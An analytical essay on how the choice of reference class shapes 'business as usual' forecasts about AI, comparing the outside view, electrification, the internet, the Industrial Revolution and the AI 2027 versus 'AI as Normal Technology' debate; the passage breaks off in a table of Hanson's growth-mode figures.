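# Choosing the reference class for "business as usual" in arguments about the future of AI

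## What "business as usual" means and how past cases define it

"Business as usual" is the future that people assume unless something specific changes it. The phrase is common in economics and climate policy, and the same idea, often called the "default", appears in debates about advanced artificial intelligence. Some forecasters expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while growth stays near its usual pace. Others expect a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, or larger. Each camp tends to treat its own expectation as the default and the other's as the claim that needs special support. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing AI with different sets of past cases. Forecasters call such a set a reference class, and they call the share of its cases that had a given outcome the base rate.

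### Three ways of continuing the past

A forecast that the US economy will carry on as usual until 2050 could mean that output will stay at its present level. Nobody forecasts the economy that way, though it is a sensible way to forecast the length of the working week. Economists more often hold the growth rate constant. At 2.4% a year, close to the average of recent decades, output would be about 1.8 times as large after 25 years (1.024^25). But growth was far slower before factories than after them, and a forecaster who expects growth to keep speeding up would raise the rate over time. If the rate started at 2.4% and gained a fifth of a percentage point every year, output would more than triple over the same 25 years.

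All three forecasters only extend the past, but each extends a different feature of it: the level, the rate, or the change in the rate. Their forecasts lie within 2.4% of each other over one year but differ by a factor of three over 25 years.

AI forecasters face the same choice. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, distinguishes "zeroth-order" forecasts, which average a handful of similar past cases and expect more of the same, from "first-order" forecasts, which project a trend. The chapter puts growth in the computing power behind leading models at 4.2-fold a year since 2010, so a forecast that holds computing power at its current level and one that holds its growth rate constant will differ widely within months. In a hypothetical example, the gaps between past breakthroughs suggest another in three to four years, while the growth of computing power suggests one in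 one and a half to two. CeSIA suggests blending the two into a forecast of two to three years with wider error bars. That is a reasonable hedge, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each method, and the historical record doesn't supply those weights.

### Three senses of "default"

People also mean different things when they call a future the default. The predictive default is whatever the base rates make likely. The counterfactual default is what would happen if nobody intervened, whether or not anybody is going to. The argumentative default is the position that stands until someone refutes it, as a defendant's innocence does in court. These can conflict. If a cook leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove, the counterfactual default is a fire, but the predictive default is no fire, because cooks nearly always come back.

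Climate researchers deliberately use "business as usual" in the counterfactual sense, because they need a baseline scenario without a policy to measure what the policy would achieve. The baseline misleads readers who take it as a prediction. Many papers and news reports called RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, "business as usual". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that a worst case was being treated as the most likely outcome.

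The philosopher Nick Bostrom titled a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) "Is the default outcome doom?" This is a counterfactual question about what would happen if people built machines far more capable than themselves without first working out how to control them. A critic might reply that humanity has survived every technology so far. That record may be a fair reason to predict survival, but people survived many of those technologies partly by taking precautions, so it is little evidence of what would happen without any.

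An exchange on the forum Less Wrong shows a different shift, from the predictive sense to the argumentative one. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) responded to a commenter called taw. By Yudkowsky's account, taw argued that people should dismiss belief in the "Singularity" out of hand because it belonged to the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky takes "Singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

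Even if the 0% figure is right, it is a base rate that supports a low probability, and no finite run of failures can justify a probability of exactly zero. Dismissing a claim "out of hand" is a much stronger conclusion, because it implies that no other evidence needs examining. A base rate is the starting point for an estimate, but whether the estimate should change depends on the evidence about the particular case, and nobody can know how strong that evidence is before examining it. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments should end, for example when replicated experiments have settled the matter, or when someone started from an improbable idea and has no positive evidence for it. Resembling earlier failed claims does not by itself put a claim in either position.

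CeSIA makes a milder version of the same inference. It argues that major shifts in the pattern of development are rare, so recent history is a decent guide to the near future, and departing from it "requires strong evidence". This is sound if it means evidence in proportion to the rarity of the event, but not if it means that someone who forecasts continuity needs no evidence, since "continuity" could still mean a constant level, a constant rate or a rising rate. Assigning the burden of proof requires an argument beyond the base rate.

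### The planning experiments

Appeals to base rates in the AI debate get much of their authority from psychology, particularly research on why plans run late. An inside view forecasts a project from its causes and details, such as the steps, the people and the likely snags. An outside view sets those details aside and forecasts from the record of similar projects. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to a strong tendency to see each problem as unique and to the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

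Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described the mechanism in 1977, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *The planning fallacy or how I ever get anything done* (2021). A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike, and none of many other possible mishaps occurs. Each mishap is unlikely, so the planner leaves it out. But if there are ten independent mishaps with a 10% chance each, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 35% (0.9^10). The planner's scenario can therefore be the most natural one to imagine and still be unlikely to happen. Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting error the planning fallacy, which is confidence that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late.

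For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The average best estimate was 33.9 days. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average, and four others had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave for the case in which everything went as badly as it could. The forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted they would take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77), but the group as a whole was too optimistic.

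Students also underestimated how long smaller tasks would take. They expected to complete a piece of coursework in 5.8 days and took 10.7, and they expected to complete chores such as fixing a bicycle in 5.0 days and took 9.2. They were on average 74% sure of meeting their coursework forecasts, but finished 37% of the coursework in the time they had predicted. When Buehler and colleagues had other students think aloud while predicting, 74% of the thoughts were about how the task would go, nearly all of them optimistic, and 7% were about past experience. Students blamed temporary, specific causes more when explaining an earlier failure of their own than when explaining a friend's.

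Yudkowsky retells the two most popular examples, which involve Christmas shopping and student essays. Shoppers who described where, when and how they would buy their presents expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail made the forecast worse without changing when they finished. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they usually finished such work one day before the deadline.

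The essay result suggests a simple remedy, which is to predict from how long similar work took before. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* (2007) recommends this for any project that broadly resembles earlier ones, and recommends ignoring whatever seems special about the new one. One of the 1994 experiments tested something close to this remedy, with mixed results. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise of about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and had the computer record when each student finished. One group predicted their finishing time without any prompting. A second group first recalled how early or late they had finished similar assignments. A third group first recalled the same thing, worked out what finishing at their typical time would mean for this exercise, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

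| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past did almost nothing by itself to reduce students' optimism. Applying it to the task removed the optimism, but individual forecasts were no more accurate, because students now overestimated the time about as often as they underestimated it. These students typically finished assignments about one day before the deadline, but they finished this exercise well before that. Buehler and colleagues note that forecasts based on the usual times would have been far too pessimistic on average. Perhaps an hour at a computer for course credit was not much like the short assignments the students had in mind. In their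 last study, observers who predicted when somebody else would finish made more use of that person's past, and they overestimated the time.

The experiments support the claim that people neglect the record of similar cases, and that attending to it corrects a bias whose direction is known. They don't support the broader claim that the outside view is better, because how much it improves any single forecast depends on how similar the cases are.

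### From finding to forecasting method

Kahneman liked to illustrate the outside view with a failure of his own. He was working with a team on a school curriculum in decision-making, and its members guessed that they would need about two years, but the book took eight. After they guessed, Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how comparable teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he guessed about two years along with everyone else.

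In a McKinsey Quarterly article, Kahneman explains how to combine the two views by starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the details. Someone guessing the height of an unknown woman in a city should begin with the average for women there, then revise upwards on learning that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke that proves nothing by itself. He defends the method more generally, on the ground that it shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

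Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large construction projects, turned this into a routine. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) presents the first practical use of reference class forecasting, on the costs of large transport projects. According to PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy*, the planner collects similar projects, works out the distribution of their results, and compares the new project with it. Suppose 80 of 100 earlier roads cost no more than 30% above their budgets. A ministry willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overspending would then add 30% to the engineers' figure, without asking what might go wrong on this particular road. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, according to Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Jason Collins's *The outside view* reports that planners have applied it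 to the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail.

Flyvbjerg holds that the method gets around both honest optimism and deliberately favorable figures. But it can do little about promoters who don't want to use it. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) recommends it only for managers who want accurate estimates, since others see a low estimate as the way to get a project started. Road and rail planners also have an advantage that few other forecasters share. Their reference class contains many finished projects with recorded budgets and costs, and hardly anyone disputes that a new road belongs in the same class as old ones.

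### One case, many classes

In other cases, choosing the class is the hard part. Suppose a baker wants to know the chance that her new shop will still be open in five years. Her town's records show that 450 of the 1,000 food shops that opened there lasted five years, a base rate of 45%. The rate was 70% (140 of 200) for shops whose owners had run a business before, as she has, and 30% (15 of 50) for shops on the street she has picked. All three figures are correct, and she belongs to all three classes. Only two earlier shops fit all three descriptions, and one of them closed, but two shops are too few to give a reliable rate.

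Averaging the three rates gives 48%, but there is no reason to include only those three. If the town is in a recession and shops that open during recessions survive 20% of the time, adding that rate lowers the average to 41%. Longer records would make the 70% and the 30% more precise, but they wouldn't show which of them applies to her.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its modern form in the twentieth century, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. He also saw that this advice fails when there are good statistics for each of two classes but almost none for their overlap, as in the baker's case.

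Frequentists define probability as a frequency within some class, so they have to choose the class. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the other main theories of probability face the same problem, including the subjectivist theory, which defines a probability as a degree of belief. A forecaster who bases a 10% degree of belief on past frequencies still has to choose which past cases to count. Statistical tools help somewhat when people make many predictions at once, as an insurer with a million policies does, but *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) concludes that these tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case.

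It would help the baker to know why shops on her street close. If rents there rise faster than takings, her experience will not protect her shop, and she should give the 30% most of the weight. If nearly all the earlier owners were beginners, the street's record is weak evidence about her. Either way she is reasoning about causes, which is the inside view. An outside view therefore rests on at least one inside judgement, that the past cases resemble the present one in the ways that matter. With roads, that judgement is so easy and uncontroversial that people don't notice they are making it.

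People disagree about which past cases AI should be compared to. Predictions about AI looked to taw like one more prophecy of a new world. The economist Robin Hanson instead expects another of the rare jumps to faster growth, like those that came with farming and industry, and extrapolates to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky, if pressed to pick a class, would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design. But he calls the whole exchange "reference class tennis" and prefers to reason from causes, because he thinks self-improving AI differs too much from anything on record.

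## The comparison with electricity and the internet

Economists call electricity and the internet general-purpose technologies. Most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them. The best-known case for putting AI in this class is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

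### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not mean that AI is minor when they call it normal. They argue against treating AI as something like a new species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They call their thesis a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They predict what they see as the median outcome and attach no probability to it.

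A reader can accept one part of this thesis without the others. AI could be an ordinary tool today and stop being one later, and a government could have good reasons to regulate AI like other technologies while doubting the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the thesis as a default in more than one sense. It is a prediction, but in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they offer it as a "historically grounded default" with which to compare more exceptional accounts. That comes close to making it the argumentative default, which is justified only if AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter.

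The prediction depends on separating four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that drafts contracts. People and firms adopt the products. Finally, the technology diffuses as people change their organizations, habits and sometimes laws to make use of it. Better methods can arrive every few months without speeding up the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that most benefits and risks arise only once people use AI, so they tell readers not to count a disappointing new model as support for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

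They argue that safety slows the later stages most where mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates the need for caution with a sepsis predictor from Epic, a maker of hospital software. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made.

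Safety can also limit how quickly AI systems improve through practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took hours to reach superhuman chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but the process took more than two decades because developers could move to harder traffic only as fast as safety allowed. In offices, the obstacle is more often that much of the knowledge a firm relies on is unwritten, so models can't access it. Exam results provide little evidence about this obstacle. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which tests memory of the law far more than the judgement needed to prepare a case.

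All of this gives reason to expect a delay between invention and use, but it doesn't show how long the delay will be. For that, Narayanan and Kapoor turn to history, particularly the economic historian Paul David's work on the electric motor.

### How factories electrified

A nineteenth-century factory typically had one large power source, such as a steam engine or a water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole floor.

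Thomas Edison's company began selling electric power in the early 1880s, and manufacturers probably first drove machinery with it in 1883. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept all the shafts and belts. One motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut.

During the 1890s some factory owners changed to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of related machines. They could switch off one department while the others ran, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the savings came to at most about 0.75% of that cost.

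The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had hung, and factories could use lighter, single-story buildings because the roof no longer carried heavy shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers who had often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

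Engineers therefore knew about the gains by 1901, but unit drive did not become the usual arrangement until the 1920s. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers still built most machines to run from belts. Cheap power was also slow to arrive. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and they did not buy most of it from utilities until the following decade. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow pace mainly to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace.

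Devine's figures show how the motor's spread compares with manufacturing productivity:

| Year | Motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the decade up to 1919 and by 72% in the decade after. In that second decade, total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labor and capital combined) grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades of growth below 1% a year.

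The electric motor was only one cause of the surge in productivity. David and Wright point out that the war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and that after 1920 an hour of industrial labor cost 50 to 70% more in real terms than a decade before. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but these industries shared expensive labor as well as cheap power. David and Wright conclude that the surge needed both, along with the decade's high investment.

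This history explains the delay, but it doesn't imply that every such technology needs 40 years. Suppose an old plant costs $80 per product to run. A new plant would cost $70 per product to run, plus $20 per product to build. The owner keeps the old plant, because $90 is more than $80. If the new plant cost only $50 to run, its total would be $70 and the owner would do better to rebuild at once. The delay depends on how big the new technology's advantage is and how long the old equipment lasts, and both could differ between AI and motors.

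It is also unclear which date to count from. A forty-year period that began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would end in the 2060s, but one that began with the first commercial computers ended long ago. David and Wright worry that economists have named so many general-purpose technologies that the concept "may be getting out of hand", and suggest that some of them are branches of deeper breakthroughs. If AI is a branch of computing, firms have already installed much of what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that much earlier technology is already in place, but they argue that earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of most work, and that the remaining delays often come from regulation or other constraints that AI can't remove.

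### The internet and a second default

David first compared the computer with the dynamo to explain a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's answer, in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), is that offices in the late 1980s were about as far along with computers as factories had been with electric motors around 1900. David expected a strong recovery in productivity growth, though not an automatic one.

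US labor productivity growth did eventually pick up, from about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s to roughly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, as firms connected their computers and reorganized around them. Growth then fell back to about its earlier rate, even as smartphones, online shopping and cloud computing spread. The dynamo comparison correctly predicted a late improvement, but the improvement lasted about a decade, while by David's account the factory system that electrification made possible supported rapid growth into the postwar decades.

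People also took up the internet much faster than factories took up motors. In Pew Research Center surveys, 14% of American adults were online in 1995 and about half were in 2000. Households needed a computer and a phone line to get online, but they didn't need a new building.

Narayanan and Kapoor put electricity and the internet in the same class, and both fit the claim that diffusion takes decades. But the two technologies suggest different futures for AI. If AI followed electricity, firms would adopt it slowly and it would have little effect on productivity for a generation, followed by a large and lasting gain. If AI followed the internet, most people would be using it within a few years, and productivity growth would rise within a decade or two and then fade. A forecaster who sees no productivity gain in 2035 would therefore have reason to keep waiting under the electricity comparison,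 but reason to doubt that a gain is coming under the internet one. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam were also delayed until after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first too small to lift the whole economy.

Neither precedent implies faster growth than usual over the long run. David reports that, by one careful measure, US total factor productivity grew by close to 1.4% a year throughout the period from 1890 to 1966, which includes the whole electrification of industry. Technologies like the electric motor have helped keep growth at its normal rate, so a forecaster who extends that rate has already assumed that more of them will arrive. A forecaster who expects AI to raise growth above that rate would have to argue that AI is bigger than its predecessors, or that it comes in addition to the inventions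 that would have arrived anyway.

### Acemoglu's task-based estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity from the tasks it can do, without choosing a historical precedent. He used a standard result called Hulten's theorem, which implies that when some tasks become cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving.

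Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of US work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut the labor cost of a task by about 27%. Labor makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on each task is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. Allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn lowers the estimate to about 0.53%.

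The theorem is reliable for small changes, so the estimate's accuracy depends on its inputs. If firms automated all the exposed tasks at the same saving, the gain would be 2.9%. If AI could do half of all tasks at half the cost, the same multiplication would give 25%, although the theorem would be a rough guide at best for a change that large. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of the AI of 2023 or earlier, and anyone who expects much more capable systems will want to change them.

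The electric motor offers another reason for caution about task-based estimates. An engineer using this method in 1895 would have multiplied fuel's 3% share of costs by a 25% saving and predicted a gain of 0.75%. Manufacturers later reported gains of 20 or 30%, which came from rearranging the factory and so reducing the cost of work unrelated to generating power. A task-based estimate is a sensible forecast for AI that firms fit into existing jobs, as they once fitted motors to the old shafts, but it can't predict what firms will gain if they redesign the work.

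### The case that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses human ability. It answers Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which begins with the pace of adoption. The group argues that criminal courts and hospitals are among the most careful users of any technology, but the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. A hospital had to approve, buy and install a sepsis predictor and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anybody.

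The group cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to help write code, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. It attributes this rapid adoption to AI being general and resembling people. A lawyer can consult a chatbot much as she would a paralegal, without learning a new system or changing how the office runs.

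Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that diffusion depends on how long people use a product and for what, not just on whether they have access to it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included using it to turn dictated notes into text. In 2024, only about 12% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

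The two surveys covered the same profession at about the same time, so the gap between 76% and 12% probably reflects what each counted as use. Both figures can be correct. The 76% figure suggests that institutions no longer control whether their staff try a new tool, while the 12% figure suggests that trying it has not yet changed much about how doctors reach decisions. With the electric motor, the gains eventually came from reorganizing work.

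The AI Futures Project's argument about AI companies is harder to answer from history. The group's forecast depends on AI companies using their own models for research, not on hospitals or factories adopting AI quickly. These companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and have strong reasons to try. If the models speed up the research that produces better models, the cycle could repeat many times before the rest of the economy has adapted to the first round. The group expects this process, known as recursive self-improvement, to begin within two to ten years and to end with AI so capable that the records of earlier technologies would be no guide to it.

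Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would get so far. A better-designed model can't by itself supply the real-world data, the experiments on people and organizations, and the institutional permission needed to build and deploy powerful AI. They point to American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow, two-decade development of self-driving cars to the danger of practicing on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On that view, development was slow because the software needed far more practice than a person does. Software that learned as efficiently as a teenager would remove much of the delay, though regulators would presumably still want a long safety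 record before allowing millions of such cars on the road.

More capable AI should also shorten delays from sunk investment, because owners would scrap working equipment sooner if the cost advantage were large enough, as in the example of the two plants. It would do less to shorten delays from licensing, liability or clinical trials, unless very capable AI also helps to change the rules, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

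Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement is not entirely settled. They write that the main limits lie outside AI systems and would hold even if those systems improved themselves. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. If the outside limits were as firm as they argue, self-improvement should make little difference to the thesis. The concession makes sense only if the strength of those limits depends partly on how capable AI becomes, as the AI Futures Project argues.

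### What both sides expect

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived. They defined this as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can therefore do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed such AI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Both sides expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

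Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with the three *AI 2027* authors about whether and how strong AGI would come. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 more years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory by making models larger, because a system would need long experience of the world to become that capable. They think their framework could remain useful if AGI develops slowly in this way.

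The agreement makes the dispute narrower than the two titles suggest. Almost nobody in it denies that present-day AI spreads much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They disagree about whether a later kind of AI would belong to the same class. The history of motors and websites is only indirect evidence on that question, because none of the earlier technologies could take over the work of the people who adopted them.

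The article also gives a reason to doubt that early evidence will settle the disagreement. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop, which three of its authors attended, and a two-day search for near-term predictions on which the camps strongly disagreed. The search failed, and all the article's authors expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025. If both views predict gradual diffusion until then, seeing it should hardly move anyone from one view to the other.

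### How fast AI is spreading

The most quoted early figures come from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024, within two years of ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts the corresponding gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours, so the calculation in effect assumes that people get a quarter more done in an hour with AI than without it.

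Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI, measured by hours of use, may have spread more slowly than the PC. Someone who paid thousands of dollars for a computer in 1983 probably meant to use it a lot, whereas trying a chatbot costs nothing. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since Amazon has changed retailing even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. Both points are fair, but hours are still the better guide to productivity in office work, where AI saves time mainly on the tasks people use it for.

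Use has grown since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the PC or the internet did. In the US, 62% of people reported using it for work or in their personal lives in May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*.

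The economic effects are harder to find. Stanford HAI reports measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks and signs that AI is hurting the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to it. But Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) that US growth was average and unemployment was below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked easy to automate.

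| | Electric motors in US factories | The internet in the US | Generative AI in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early uptake | Under 5% of machine power after 16 years | About half of adults five years after 14% were online | 40% of adults within two years, 62% after three and a half |
| What users had to install | New machines, and eventually new buildings | A computer and a connection | Usually nothing new |
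| Effect on growth | Surge after about 40 years | Faster productivity growth for about a decade | None visible in overall growth by May 2026 |

The number of people using AI is much closer to the internet's early user numbers than to electricity's, and if anything it is ahead of the internet's. The low share of work hours spent using AI in 2024 and the lack of any visible effect on growth fit both precedents, because each technology had a long early period with little effect on the national figures. They would also fit a technology that never raised productivity much.

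Those figures may miss some of AI's early benefit. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. That value equals around half a percent of GDP but isn't counted in it, because GDP records what people spend. David made the same point about computers, whose early benefits often took the form of better services that official statistics missed.

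The money going into AI fits neither precedent well. Stanford HAI reports that corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 and that revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates. Revenue is stronger evidence than survey answers about whether people have ever used a chatbot, because it measures what customers are willing to pay. But customers also pay for experiments that fail, and railways and early internet companies attracted heavy investment well before most of the gains appeared.

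AI companies also use AI in their own research, which is unusual but not wholly new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. People still had to do most of that work, which kept the feedback loop slow. Telling whether AI is different would require measuring how much faster research goes when AI does more of it, which surveys of the general public can't do.

### What would count against "normal"

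Critics can fairly ask whether the word "normal" rules anything out. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is "almost tautological" in many readers' minds, and describe it as a weak claim that a long causal chain connects better AI to its effects on society. None of their opponents denies this. Thompson, who admires the essay, lists things that are normal for a new technology: financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, a chaotic early period before regulation, and arms races between attackers and defenders. AI could cause all of these at once and still be normal by this standard. A technology would also count as normal whether it spread in five years, like the internet, or in forty, like the electric motor.

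*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum Less Wrong, objects to the steps from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" to "AI is normal". The objection holds for the last step. An epidemic also begins gradually and resembles earlier epidemics in its first weeks. A normal technology should start gradually, but the AI Futures Project also expects a gradual start, because it forecasts growth that becomes very fast without sudden jumps.

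The thesis makes some falsifiable predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions in controlled trials, but if either proved wrong, that would be evidence mainly against the idea that human performance is close to the limit in that area, and less against slow diffusion. They also predict that diffusion will stay slow wherever mistakes are costly. That prediction would be wrong if, within a few years, hospitals, courts and banks let modern AI make most of their important decisions without human review.

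Electrification is a benchmark for how fast AI spreads through the economy as a whole. Electric motors took 20 years to go from under 5% of factory power to just over half. If AI use rose from at most 3.5% of work hours in 2024 to half by 2030, it would have made roughly the same gain in six years. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that diffusion takes decades, provided people were using AI for substantial work and not just leaving it open on their screens.

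Productivity would be a stronger test because it reflects what people gain from AI, not just how often they use it. David and Wright quote figures showing that total factor productivity across the private US economy rose by 22%, or about 2% a year, in the 1920s, the best decade of factory electrification. Several years of growth at two or three times that rate, caused mainly by AI, would put AI outside the range of both electricity and the internet. Slower growth would not confirm the thesis in the same way, since both camps expect ordinary growth until AI can do nearly everything people can.

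## The comparison with the Industrial Revolution and the rise of farming

Electricity helped to keep economic growth near its usual rate, whereas farming and industry raised that rate. By rough estimates, the human economy took more than 200,000 years to double before farming and a little under a thousand years after it. The world economy now doubles in about 20 years. A forecaster who puts AI in this class expects it to raise the growth rate again, perhaps many times over. The comparison is so common that many AI forecasters define "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

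### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a sum of exponential curves, each with its own constant growth rate, to estimates of world output over the past two million years. A fast-growing curve can start out too small to notice, then overtake the others and set the growth rate of the whole economy, much as a few early farming communities came to outnumber the foragers around them.

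In this fit, output doubled every 230,000 years among foragers, every 860 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. Farming made growth about 267 times faster (230,000/860), and industry made it about 57 times faster again (860/15). If AI sped up growth as much as farming did, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to about three weeks (15/267 of a year). If AI sped it up only as much as industry did, the doubling time would fall to about three months (15/57 of a year).

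Hanson's own forecast of one to two weeks comes from a second fit. The first fit is a simple sum of curves, which makes transitions fairly sharp. Because the change from farming to industry was gradual, this fit needs an extra curve between the two, with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson found this curve hard to interpret and preferred the second fit, which drops it and lets neighboring modes blend slowly.

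| Mode | Doubling time, first fit | Doubling time, second fit |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farmers | 860 years | 909 years |
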